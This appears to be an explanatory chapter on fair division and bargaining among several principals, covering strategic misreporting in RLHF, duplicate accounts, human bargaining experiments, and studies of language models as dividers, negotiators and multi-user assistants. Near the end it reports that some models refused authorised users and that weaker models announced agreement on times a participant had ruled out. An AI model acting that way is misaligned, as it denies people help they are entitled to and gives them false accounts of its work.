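The rules work because the model lets teams misreport very little. Every hour up to a team's ideal counts equally, any hour beyond it counts for nothing, and all teams get the same total time. A team can't claim that its hours matter more than another team's or lose their value more slowly, which was B's lie. But an honest team can't report such things either, so the model can't represent B's diminishing returns. Kawase and colleagues mention a more general model that can, in which deciding whether an envy-free and efficient division exists is NP-complete.

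An earlier rule, dominant resource fairness, has the same three properties under a different restriction. Each party must need the resources in fixed proportions, so a party that needs 4 gigabytes of memory for every processor gains nothing from extra memory without extra processors. Many computing jobs fit this description reasonably well.

The two rules for ideal mixes differ in whether teams can gain by colluding. Under water filling, no group of teams can misreport so that one member gains and none loses. Kawase and colleagues found a four-team case where, under the quadratic rule, two teams can both gain by lying together, with one raising its overlap from 80 to 88 per cent. But the quadratic rule can be much better for the worst-off team. Its smallest overlap is never less than half the smallest overlap under water filling, and with n teams it can be n/2 times as large.

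### Strategic feedback in RLHF

People who compare a model's answers can also lie to influence it. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examined methods that learn each person's rewards separately, including the utilitarian version of the method that Zhong and colleagues developed for honest feedback.

Suppose Alice values only detail in an answer and Bob values only caution. A balanced answer scores 0.5 on both, while a blunt one scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on caution. The balanced answer is worth 1 in total and the blunt answer 0.75, so the utilitarian rule chooses the balanced one. If Alice labels comparisons as if she disliked caution as much as she likes detail, her reported value for the balanced answer drops to 0. The blunt answer then has the higher total, and she gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. If Bob values both qualities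 equally, the same lie gets Alice the blunt answer under MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the smallest reward.

The damage can be much larger than the liar's gain. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a worst case in which one person slightly prefers an answer that is worthless to everyone else. The answer also has a prominent feature that nobody cares about, perhaps an unusual layout. The person pretends to care intensely about that feature, so the system chooses the answer, and total welfare falls from near its maximum to almost nothing.

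Making the method strategyproof can also lower total welfare. Suppose ten users each have a different favourite policy, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all ten value one compromise at 0.99. The compromise is worth 9.9 in total, and each favourite only about 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply a theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof rule must follow one fixed person, choose between two fixed policies, or choose at random among such rules. If many policies could turn out to be the compromise, such a rule will hardly ever select the right one. With k people, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited data.

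Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the model can adjust each feature of its answers independently. Their method estimates how much each person values each feature, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best by a cautious estimate of those medians. Someone who wants more caution can't gain by exaggerating, because if the median value for caution is negative, it stays the same however extreme their own value becomes. Estimation errors allow some gain, but it shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per person. The independence assumption is demanding, since a more cautious answer often has to leave out detail.

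Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of people and comparisons grow. Their proof treats the median preference as close to the average, but the two can differ however large the population is. If six people in ten each lose 1 from a change and the other four each gain 3, the average favours the change and the median opposes it. In the refusals example, the median gives the three users who want refusals no influence, whereas Nash's rule gives them a refusal rate of 30 per cent.

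### One party, two accounts

A principal can still manipulate a strategyproof rule by changing the number of principals. In the refusals example, one of the three users who favor refusals could open five more accounts. Eight accounts would then favor refusals and seven would oppose them, so the median would shift, and the model would go from refusing no borderline requests to refusing all of them.

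Equal shares have the same weakness. If ten teams share 90 hours equally, each gets 9. A team that registers twice gets two of eleven shares, or 16.4 hours. The more teams there are, the closer registering twice comes to doubling a team's share.

Under the bargaining rules, B gains about as much from opening a second account as from lying, and B can do both. In the table, each of B's accounts reports a utility only for the hours that account receives.

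| What B does | Hours to B (Nash) | Hours to B (Kalai-Smorodinsky) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, one account | 30 | 34.4 |
| Claims every hour is worth the same, one account | 45 | 45 |
| Honest about its curve, two accounts | 45 | 45 |
| Claims every hour is worth the same, two accounts | 60 | 60 |

In a joint decision, if one of the three users who favour refusals opens four more accounts, each side has seven accounts and Nash's rule raises the refusal rate from 30 to 50 per cent. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules give 50 per cent with or without the extra accounts, because a copy of an existing user doesn't change who is worst off. For the same reason, those rules would give one user as much influence as nine on the other side. Extra accounts affect Nash's rule much as near-duplicate answers affect the rewards that Halpern and colleagues analysed.

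Under Nash's rule, merging often hurts the parties that merge, just as splitting can help. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol divide 90 hours, each values every hour equally, and nobody gets anything without an agreement. Each gets 30 hours, so Alice and Bob have 60 between them. If Alice and Bob bargain as one party, they get half of the total, which is only 45 hours. This is Harsanyi's joint-bargaining paradox. It seems paradoxical because people usually join forces to get more. Alice and Bob lose hours because Nash's product has one factor per party, and merging leaves them with one factor instead of two.

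Alice and Bob gain from merging if they could secure more than 30 hours without Carol and the rule treats that amount as their joint disagreement payoff. If they could get 72 hours, for example, they receive those 72 and half of the other 18, for a total of 81, and Carol gets 9.

### Fixed weights and verified identity

A scheduler can fix each team's weight in advance and divide it among however many accounts the team opens. Suppose teams A and B each have half the weight. If B opens two accounts with a quarter each and reports its curve honestly, Nash's rule gives each account 15 hours, so B again gets 30 in total. Fixed weights also remove Harsanyi's paradox. If Alice and Bob keep their combined weight of two-thirds when they merge, they get 60 hours.

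Even with fixed weights, a second account would help a little under some other utility functions, because the rule would credit the valuable first hours to each account separately. Fixed weights also don't stop B from claiming that every hour is worth the same.

Fixed weights can be set only after someone has decided what each party is entitled to. The scheduler usually also needs a record of which accounts belong to the same party. Weights based on payment are an exception, because two accounts that each paid for a quarter of the cluster have the same total weight as one that paid for half. But a developer who wants every member of the public to count equally can't base weights on payment, and has to check that each account belongs to a different person.

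Such checks need a verifier the principals trust and users willing to give up some anonymity. They also don't prevent people from selling their accounts or agreeing on what to report. Water filling resists false reports by a group, but many other rules don't, including some that are strategyproof for individuals.

Even perfect checks can't determine what should count as one principal. If a company divides a research team in two for ordinary management reasons, nobody has lied or opened a false account, yet a scheduler that gives every team an equal share would give the same researchers more hours. Someone has to decide whether the shares belong to teams, to individual researchers or to whoever pays for the cluster. A scheduler that deals only with AI agents may be unable to tell whether ten agents work for ten people or for one.

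## Do people accept these splits, and do AI systems produce them?

People may reject a split even when the principals report honestly and are counted correctly. The axioms describe what a split should look like, but the people affected may care about something else. Experimenters have tested this by giving people bargaining problems for which the rules prescribe different splits and paying them according to the agreements they reach.

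### Equal money

Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-Person Bargaining*, had 60 male students bargain face to face in pairs. Pairs that failed to agree on a division got only a small fee for taking part. Each pair did one of three tasks, with ten pairs per task. The table gives the amounts in cents for the first and second player.

| Task | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian, in money | Agreed by all ten pairs |
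|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide a dollar | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Divide a dollar, with at most 60 cents for the first player | 50, 50 | 37.5, 62.5 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Divide 60 chips, each worth 2 cents to the first player and 1 cent to the second | 60, 30 | 60, 30 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |

The second task counts against the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The limit lowers the first player's ideal, so the solution gives the second player more money, but no pair did this. The third task counts against both this solution and Nash's rule. Doubling the value of a chip to the first player only changes the scale of that player's payoffs, so both rules still give each player 30 chips. The pairs gave the first player 20 chips and the second 40, although this cut their total earnings from 90 cents to 80. Only the egalitarian rule, with money as the common scale, fits all three tasks.

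But Nash's axiom is about utility, and a cent may not be worth the same to everyone. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf avoided this problem in a 1979 experiment, described in their 1982 paper *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*. Players bargained anonymously over lottery tickets through computer terminals. A player with 40 per cent of the tickets had a 40 per cent chance of winning a personal prize and otherwise got nothing. With only two possible outcomes, a player's utility is their chance of winning, whatever they think about money or risk.

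In one game, the prizes were $1.25 for one player and $3.75 for the other. Nash's rule gives each player half of the lottery tickets, while equal expected winnings would require giving the player with the smaller prize 75% of them, 50 percentage points more than the other player. Among the 11 pairs in which both players knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got 35 points more on average. Among the 8 pairs in which each player knew only their own prize, that player got 2.5 points less.

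These results suggest that people follow Nash's third axiom only when they can't compare what each of them stands to win. Roth and Malouf also considered the explanation that people divide equally whatever they can see, which still includes the tickets when players don't know each other's prizes. In a further experiment, they observed systematic violations of the axiom even when players had only partial information, which fits this second explanation.

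The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution matched the results poorly here too. When both prizes were $1 and one player could have at most 60 per cent of the tickets, it implied a gap of 25 points. The observed gap averaged less than 2 points in both groups.

Two research teams sharing a cluster can see the hours but not each other's utility functions. If they behaved like these players, they would probably settle on 45 hours each. A scheduler that gave team A 60 hours under Nash's rule would have to explain to team B why learning quickly from its first few experiments left it with 15 fewer hours than an equal split.

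### Fallbacks and earned claims

In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) tested the rules on 210 people in Paris and Tokyo, all but one of them students. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens between two virtual farms, and could chat and exchange proposals freely. The farms differed in how many eggs a hen laid, how tax affected large producers and how many hens each player would get if the talks failed. The players earned real money from the eggs.

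Across twelve versions of the problem, players most often agreed to equal earnings. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both predicted the agreements poorly, partly because players cared about the scale of earnings, which both rules ignore. Another reason is that the agreements responded only weakly to each player's fallback, the amount they would get without a deal. In five versions, equal earnings gave one player less than their fallback. A significant share of pairs still chose equality when it cost that player up to 44 per cent of their fallback, but few did when it cost 62 per cent or more.

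On average, the agreements came closest to a rule called deal-me-out. It divides the earnings equally unless that would leave someone below their fallback, in which case that person gets exactly their fallback. Applied to hours, it would give A 45 hours if A could get 27 elsewhere, and 50 hours if A could get 50 elsewhere. With those fallbacks as disagreement payoffs, Nash's rule would give A 69 hours in the first case and 77 in the second. Players therefore mostly treated being able to leave as a reason for a minimum share, not for a larger share of the gains.

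The stakes were small. Participants in Paris earned about €11 on average over twelve rounds, so giving up 44 per cent of a fallback for the sake of equality cost them well under a euro. A company negotiating over a large computing budget might be less generous. The results were similar in Paris and Tokyo, so a purely local custom is unlikely to explain them, but students in both cities may be more willing than professional negotiators to split things equally.

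Nobody had earned the better position in these experiments. Navarro and Veszteg assigned the farms at random, and in the earlier studies the experimenters set the limits and prizes. Equal division is a natural response to an advantage that comes from luck, so the results are weak evidence of how people would divide a cluster for which A paid two-thirds of the cost. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) cites other studies in which people who knew about the recipients' needs and merits took them into account. A team that paid more might therefore reject an equal split, and the other team might agree with that objection.

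### Envy or inequality

Most experiments can't distinguish envy-freeness from equality, because everyone wants more money and so envies anyone who has more. *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2007) separated the two by giving people different values for the same objects. The 204 participants, mostly economics, business and law students in Bonn, bargained anonymously by computer and earned about €9 on average.

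In some rounds, two players divided four objects, and two efficient splits stood out, only one of which was envy-free. The envy-free split was the less equal of the two in half of these rounds and the more equal in the rest. The table gives typical payoffs and the choices of 72 pairs in each case.

| Case | Payoffs in the envy-free split | Payoffs in the other split | Pairs choosing the envy-free split | Pairs choosing the other split |
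|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-free split is less equal | 55, 38 | 46, 47 | 4 | 62 |
| Envy-free split is more equal | 47, 46 | 35, 52 | 66 | 0 |

In the first case, most pairs chose the split worth 46 and 47, although the first player valued the other player's objects at 60. Equality mattered more to them than avoiding envy. Envy still had a small effect. The more equal split was slightly more popular when it was also envy-free, and the difference in choices between the two cases was statistically significant.

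This experiment may underestimate envy, as Herreiner and Puppe acknowledge, because the objects were only tokens for money, so players who had been paid could compare only the amounts. A team that has to work all week on a slow machine next to a team with a fast one might care more about the machines themselves.

People may also judge differently when they divide things for others, which is closer to the position of an AI scheduler. Herreiner and Puppe (2007), in *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, gave 267 Bonn students hypothetical problems and asked them to choose the fairest division, in most cases while acting as an impartial arbiter. One problem had two splits with identical payoffs of 40, 52 and 52, so equality couldn't decide between them, but only one was envy-free. Twenty-eight per cent chose the envy-free split and 12.5 per cent chose the other, so envy-freeness did influence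 the choice.

Many of the students also wasted something for the sake of equality. In the simplest problem, an arbiter who handed out all three goods would give two people payoffs of 49 and 53. Seventy per cent threw away the least valuable good, leaving payoffs of 49 and 48. This conflicts with Pareto efficiency, which nearly all the bargaining rules require. When people bargained for their own money in the other experiment, 85 per cent of two-person agreements and 92 per cent of three-person agreements were efficient. The two experiments used different problems, so the change from arbiter to bargainer may not be the only reason for the difference.

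### Language models as dividers

Hosseini and Khanna gave the questionnaire problems to four language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and asked each model every problem 100 times. The models chose equal payoffs far less often than the students had. They more often chose splits that were efficient or envy-free, even when the payoffs were very unequal.

It isn't always clear that the students' answers were better. In one problem, three people value four goods as follows:

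| Person | Good A | Good B | Good C | Good D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 45 | 52 |

The students' most common answer, given by 33 per cent, was to give D to the first person, A and B to the second and C to the third, for a payoff of 45 each. GPT-4o gave this answer once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. But giving A to the first person, B and C to the second and D to the third produces payoffs of 48, 60 and 52, so everyone is better off and nobody envies anyone. Some of the students may have overlooked this split, and a scheduler trained to copy their answers would leave all three people worse off than they would be under it.

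In another problem, the models rarely found an equal split that had no such drawback. Three goods were worth 45, 40 and 45 to the people who received them, and there were 5 units of money to hand out. Giving the money to the second person makes all three payoffs equal and wastes nothing. Fifty-five per cent of the students found this answer, compared with 8 per cent of GPT-4o's attempts, 2 per cent of Gemini's and none of the other two models'.

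GPT-4o and Claude were much better at recognising equal splits than at finding them. When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of four or five allocations, GPT-4o picked the equal one more than 60 per cent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude picked it more than 70 per cent of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still almost never picked it. When generating their own answers, the models tended to hand out goods one at a time to whoever valued them highly, which often leads to a large total payoff but rarely to equal payoffs. Telling a model to care about equality didn't help much. GPT-4o then minimised inequality in only about 17 per cent of its answers, and the others did so less often.

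The answers also changed when the prompt listed the goods or the people in a different order. A scheduler that divides hours differently when team B's name comes first violates the symmetry axiom, which almost nobody disputes. Newer models are much better at mathematics and probably make fewer of these mistakes, but that doesn't determine whether a model should aim for equality, efficiency or the absence of envy. An operator can avoid both problems by choosing a rule and computing the split with ordinary software, using the model only to collect the preferences and explain the result.

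### Language models as traders

A model may behave differently when it has a stake in the outcome. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies that compare models with people in strategic games, and finds that models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to the game's equilibrium than people. Being closer to equilibrium is quite different from being fairer, since an equilibrium offer can be very unfair. The review could rarely establish how large the differences between models and people were.

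In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how players bargained as well as what they gained. They recruited 216 people online to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Everyone valued green chips at 50 cents, but each player had private values, between 10 cents and $1, for the other colours. Players took turns proposing trades and earned whatever their chips gained in value.

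GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built Bayesian program then played from the same starting positions, each only against copies of itself. The Bayesian program kept track of what the other players' values might be, ruled out those that didn't fit their decisions, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

| Players | Share of the largest possible total gain | Typical proposal |
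|---|---|---|
| Bayesian program | 74–80% | Asks for more chips than it offers, often rejected |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% | People: about one chip for one; GPT-4o: gives more than it asks for |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | Gives more than it asks for |

People couldn't see how much others valued the chips, so they tended to swap equal numbers of them. Roth and Malouf's players may have split the tickets equally for a similar reason, since the tickets were all they could see. GPT-4o gained about as much as people did, but by making generous offers that other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted. Some model proposals offered five chips for every one requested.

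An agent loses little by being generous when the other agents are generous too. The study never mixed the three kinds of player, but an agent that gives away five chips for one would presumably do badly against the Bayesian program. A principal whose agent concedes too easily could therefore lose out, even if that agent does well in tests against copies of itself. Qian and colleagues also tried two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose valid trades.

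### When each principal sends an agent

If each principal sends its own agent, choosing a model becomes a strategic decision. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025) analysed this decision as a game in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*. They had agents negotiate over items that they valued differently, and measured how well each model did against each of the others. In an equilibrium of this game, principals choose their agents, possibly at random, and none would gain by switching.

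Among nine model variants and several simpler programs, o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best balance of total welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. More strategic guidance in the prompt reduced obvious mistakes. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. This gives principals an incentive to use an agent that refuses to compromise, because it can gain at the expense of agents that are more willing to agree.

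People may also make a worse opening offer to a principal represented by an AI than to one who bargains in person, even when they know that a human stands to benefit. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), participants in Osaka divided 100 points by alternating offers with either another person or a GPT-based agent, and they offered the agent less. When the agent's earnings could go to another participant, people became more willing to accept its unfair offers but didn't offer it significantly more.

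### Better agents as bargaining power

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested newer models in 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller. The agents had to agree on how many units the buyer would order and what it would pay in total, or both would get nothing. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The nine models came from three companies:

| Company | Strongest model | Middle | Weakest | Buyer's average share of the gains when both sides use the same model |
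|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 40% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-14B | 70% |

Stronger models created more value. In the main tests, the three strongest captured 98.9 per cent of the possible gains, before counting the cost of delay, and the three weakest captured 91 per cent. The weakest models also accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations. The strongest models never did this. Such a contract breaks the basic rule that nobody should end up worse off than with no agreement. Simple software that checks each side's profit before signing could prevent such contracts.

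A stronger model can also win a larger share for its principal. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini negotiated, swapping their buyer and seller roles changed the split by roughly 17 percentage points. Liang and Xu also describe Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which Claude agents traded employees' real belongings on their behalf, and the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less.

The advantage of having a better agent differs from the threats and outside options that bargaining theory usually considers. A principal may have the better agent simply because it can afford a better model, even if it has no better alternative, greater need or stronger claim. When both sides upgrade, part of the benefit cancels out, as with spending on threats, but the money isn't entirely wasted because better agents also find better deals.

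Giving both sides the same model removes the difference in ability, but it doesn't make the division neutral. If a marketplace gave every user an agent from the same company, its choice of company could move the buyer's average share from 40 to 70 per cent. An equal division isn't necessarily the right standard, since the buyer and seller are in different positions, but those positions don't change with the supplier. A strong model also doesn't always bargain well for its principal. Qwen3-Max captured about as much total value as the other two strongest models, but as a seller against them it kept only 27 per cent of the gains.

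In Liang and Xu's main design, the prompt gave each agent a discount factor for every round of delay. These factors explained 90 per cent of the systematic variation in how the gains were divided. The models' capability, the level of demand and the choice of first proposer together explained the rest.

The theory of alternating offers treats patience as a real characteristic of each party, but a principal can set its agent's patience to any value. A buyer who urgently needs parts can tell its agent to bargain as though it could wait all year. This is much like misreporting preferences to a scheduler, and it weakens the case for treating a patient party's larger share as the natural result of bargaining. In the study, however, each agent was given the other's discount factor, which a real opponent would have to guess. The best setting also depended on the model and on whether it was buying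 or selling, so claiming unlimited patience isn't always best.

A shared system that applies one fixed rule reduces these advantages because there are no offers to negotiate. But unless the rule is strategyproof, a more capable agent may still be better at working out which false report would benefit its principal.

### One agent for several users

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models as assistants to several users at once. The interfaces had no separate roles for different users, so the tests put everyone's messages, labelled with their names, into a single user's turn. There were three tasks:

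1. *Conflicting instructions.* The model decides which users' instructions to follow, according to their authority and the organisation's goals, and then carries them out. The score for deciding falls if the model accepts an instruction it should refuse or refuses one it should accept.
2. *Restricted information.* The model guards something like a salary database. It has to answer authorised users and refuse the others, some of whom falsely claim to have permission.
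3. *Scheduling a meeting.* The model finds out when people are free and proposes a time that suits everyone who must attend.

The table gives scores out of 100 for some of the models, with the average over all five measures in the last column.

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Protecting information | Helping authorised users | Scheduling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
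| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

The best models nearly always recognised whose instructions took priority, but they were still less reliable when users disagreed. GPT-5.6-Sol carried out instructions correctly 94.2 per cent of the time when users agreed and 86.8 per cent when they didn't. It almost never revealed restricted information, but it often failed to help people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting information fell from 99.7 in the first round of a conversation to 91.1 in the tenth, so a short test could make it look safer than it is.

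Scheduling was the hardest task. Even GLM-5.3 failed one time in five, and it did worse when participants didn't reveal all their constraints at once. Some weaker models announced an agreement on a time that a participant had said was impossible.

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and GLM-5.3 are among the newest models in any of these studies, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. The users and organisations were artificial, and another language model played the users in the second and third tasks. People who reviewed 60 sampled cases from those tasks mostly found the cases realistic.

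High scores on this benchmark show that a model can follow priorities somebody else has set, but not that it can weigh competing interests fairly. The first task doesn't penalize a model for ignoring how strongly a lower-ranked user feels. In the scheduling task, any time that meets the stated constraints counts as a success, so an assistant could get a perfect score while giving the same person the least convenient time for every meeting.
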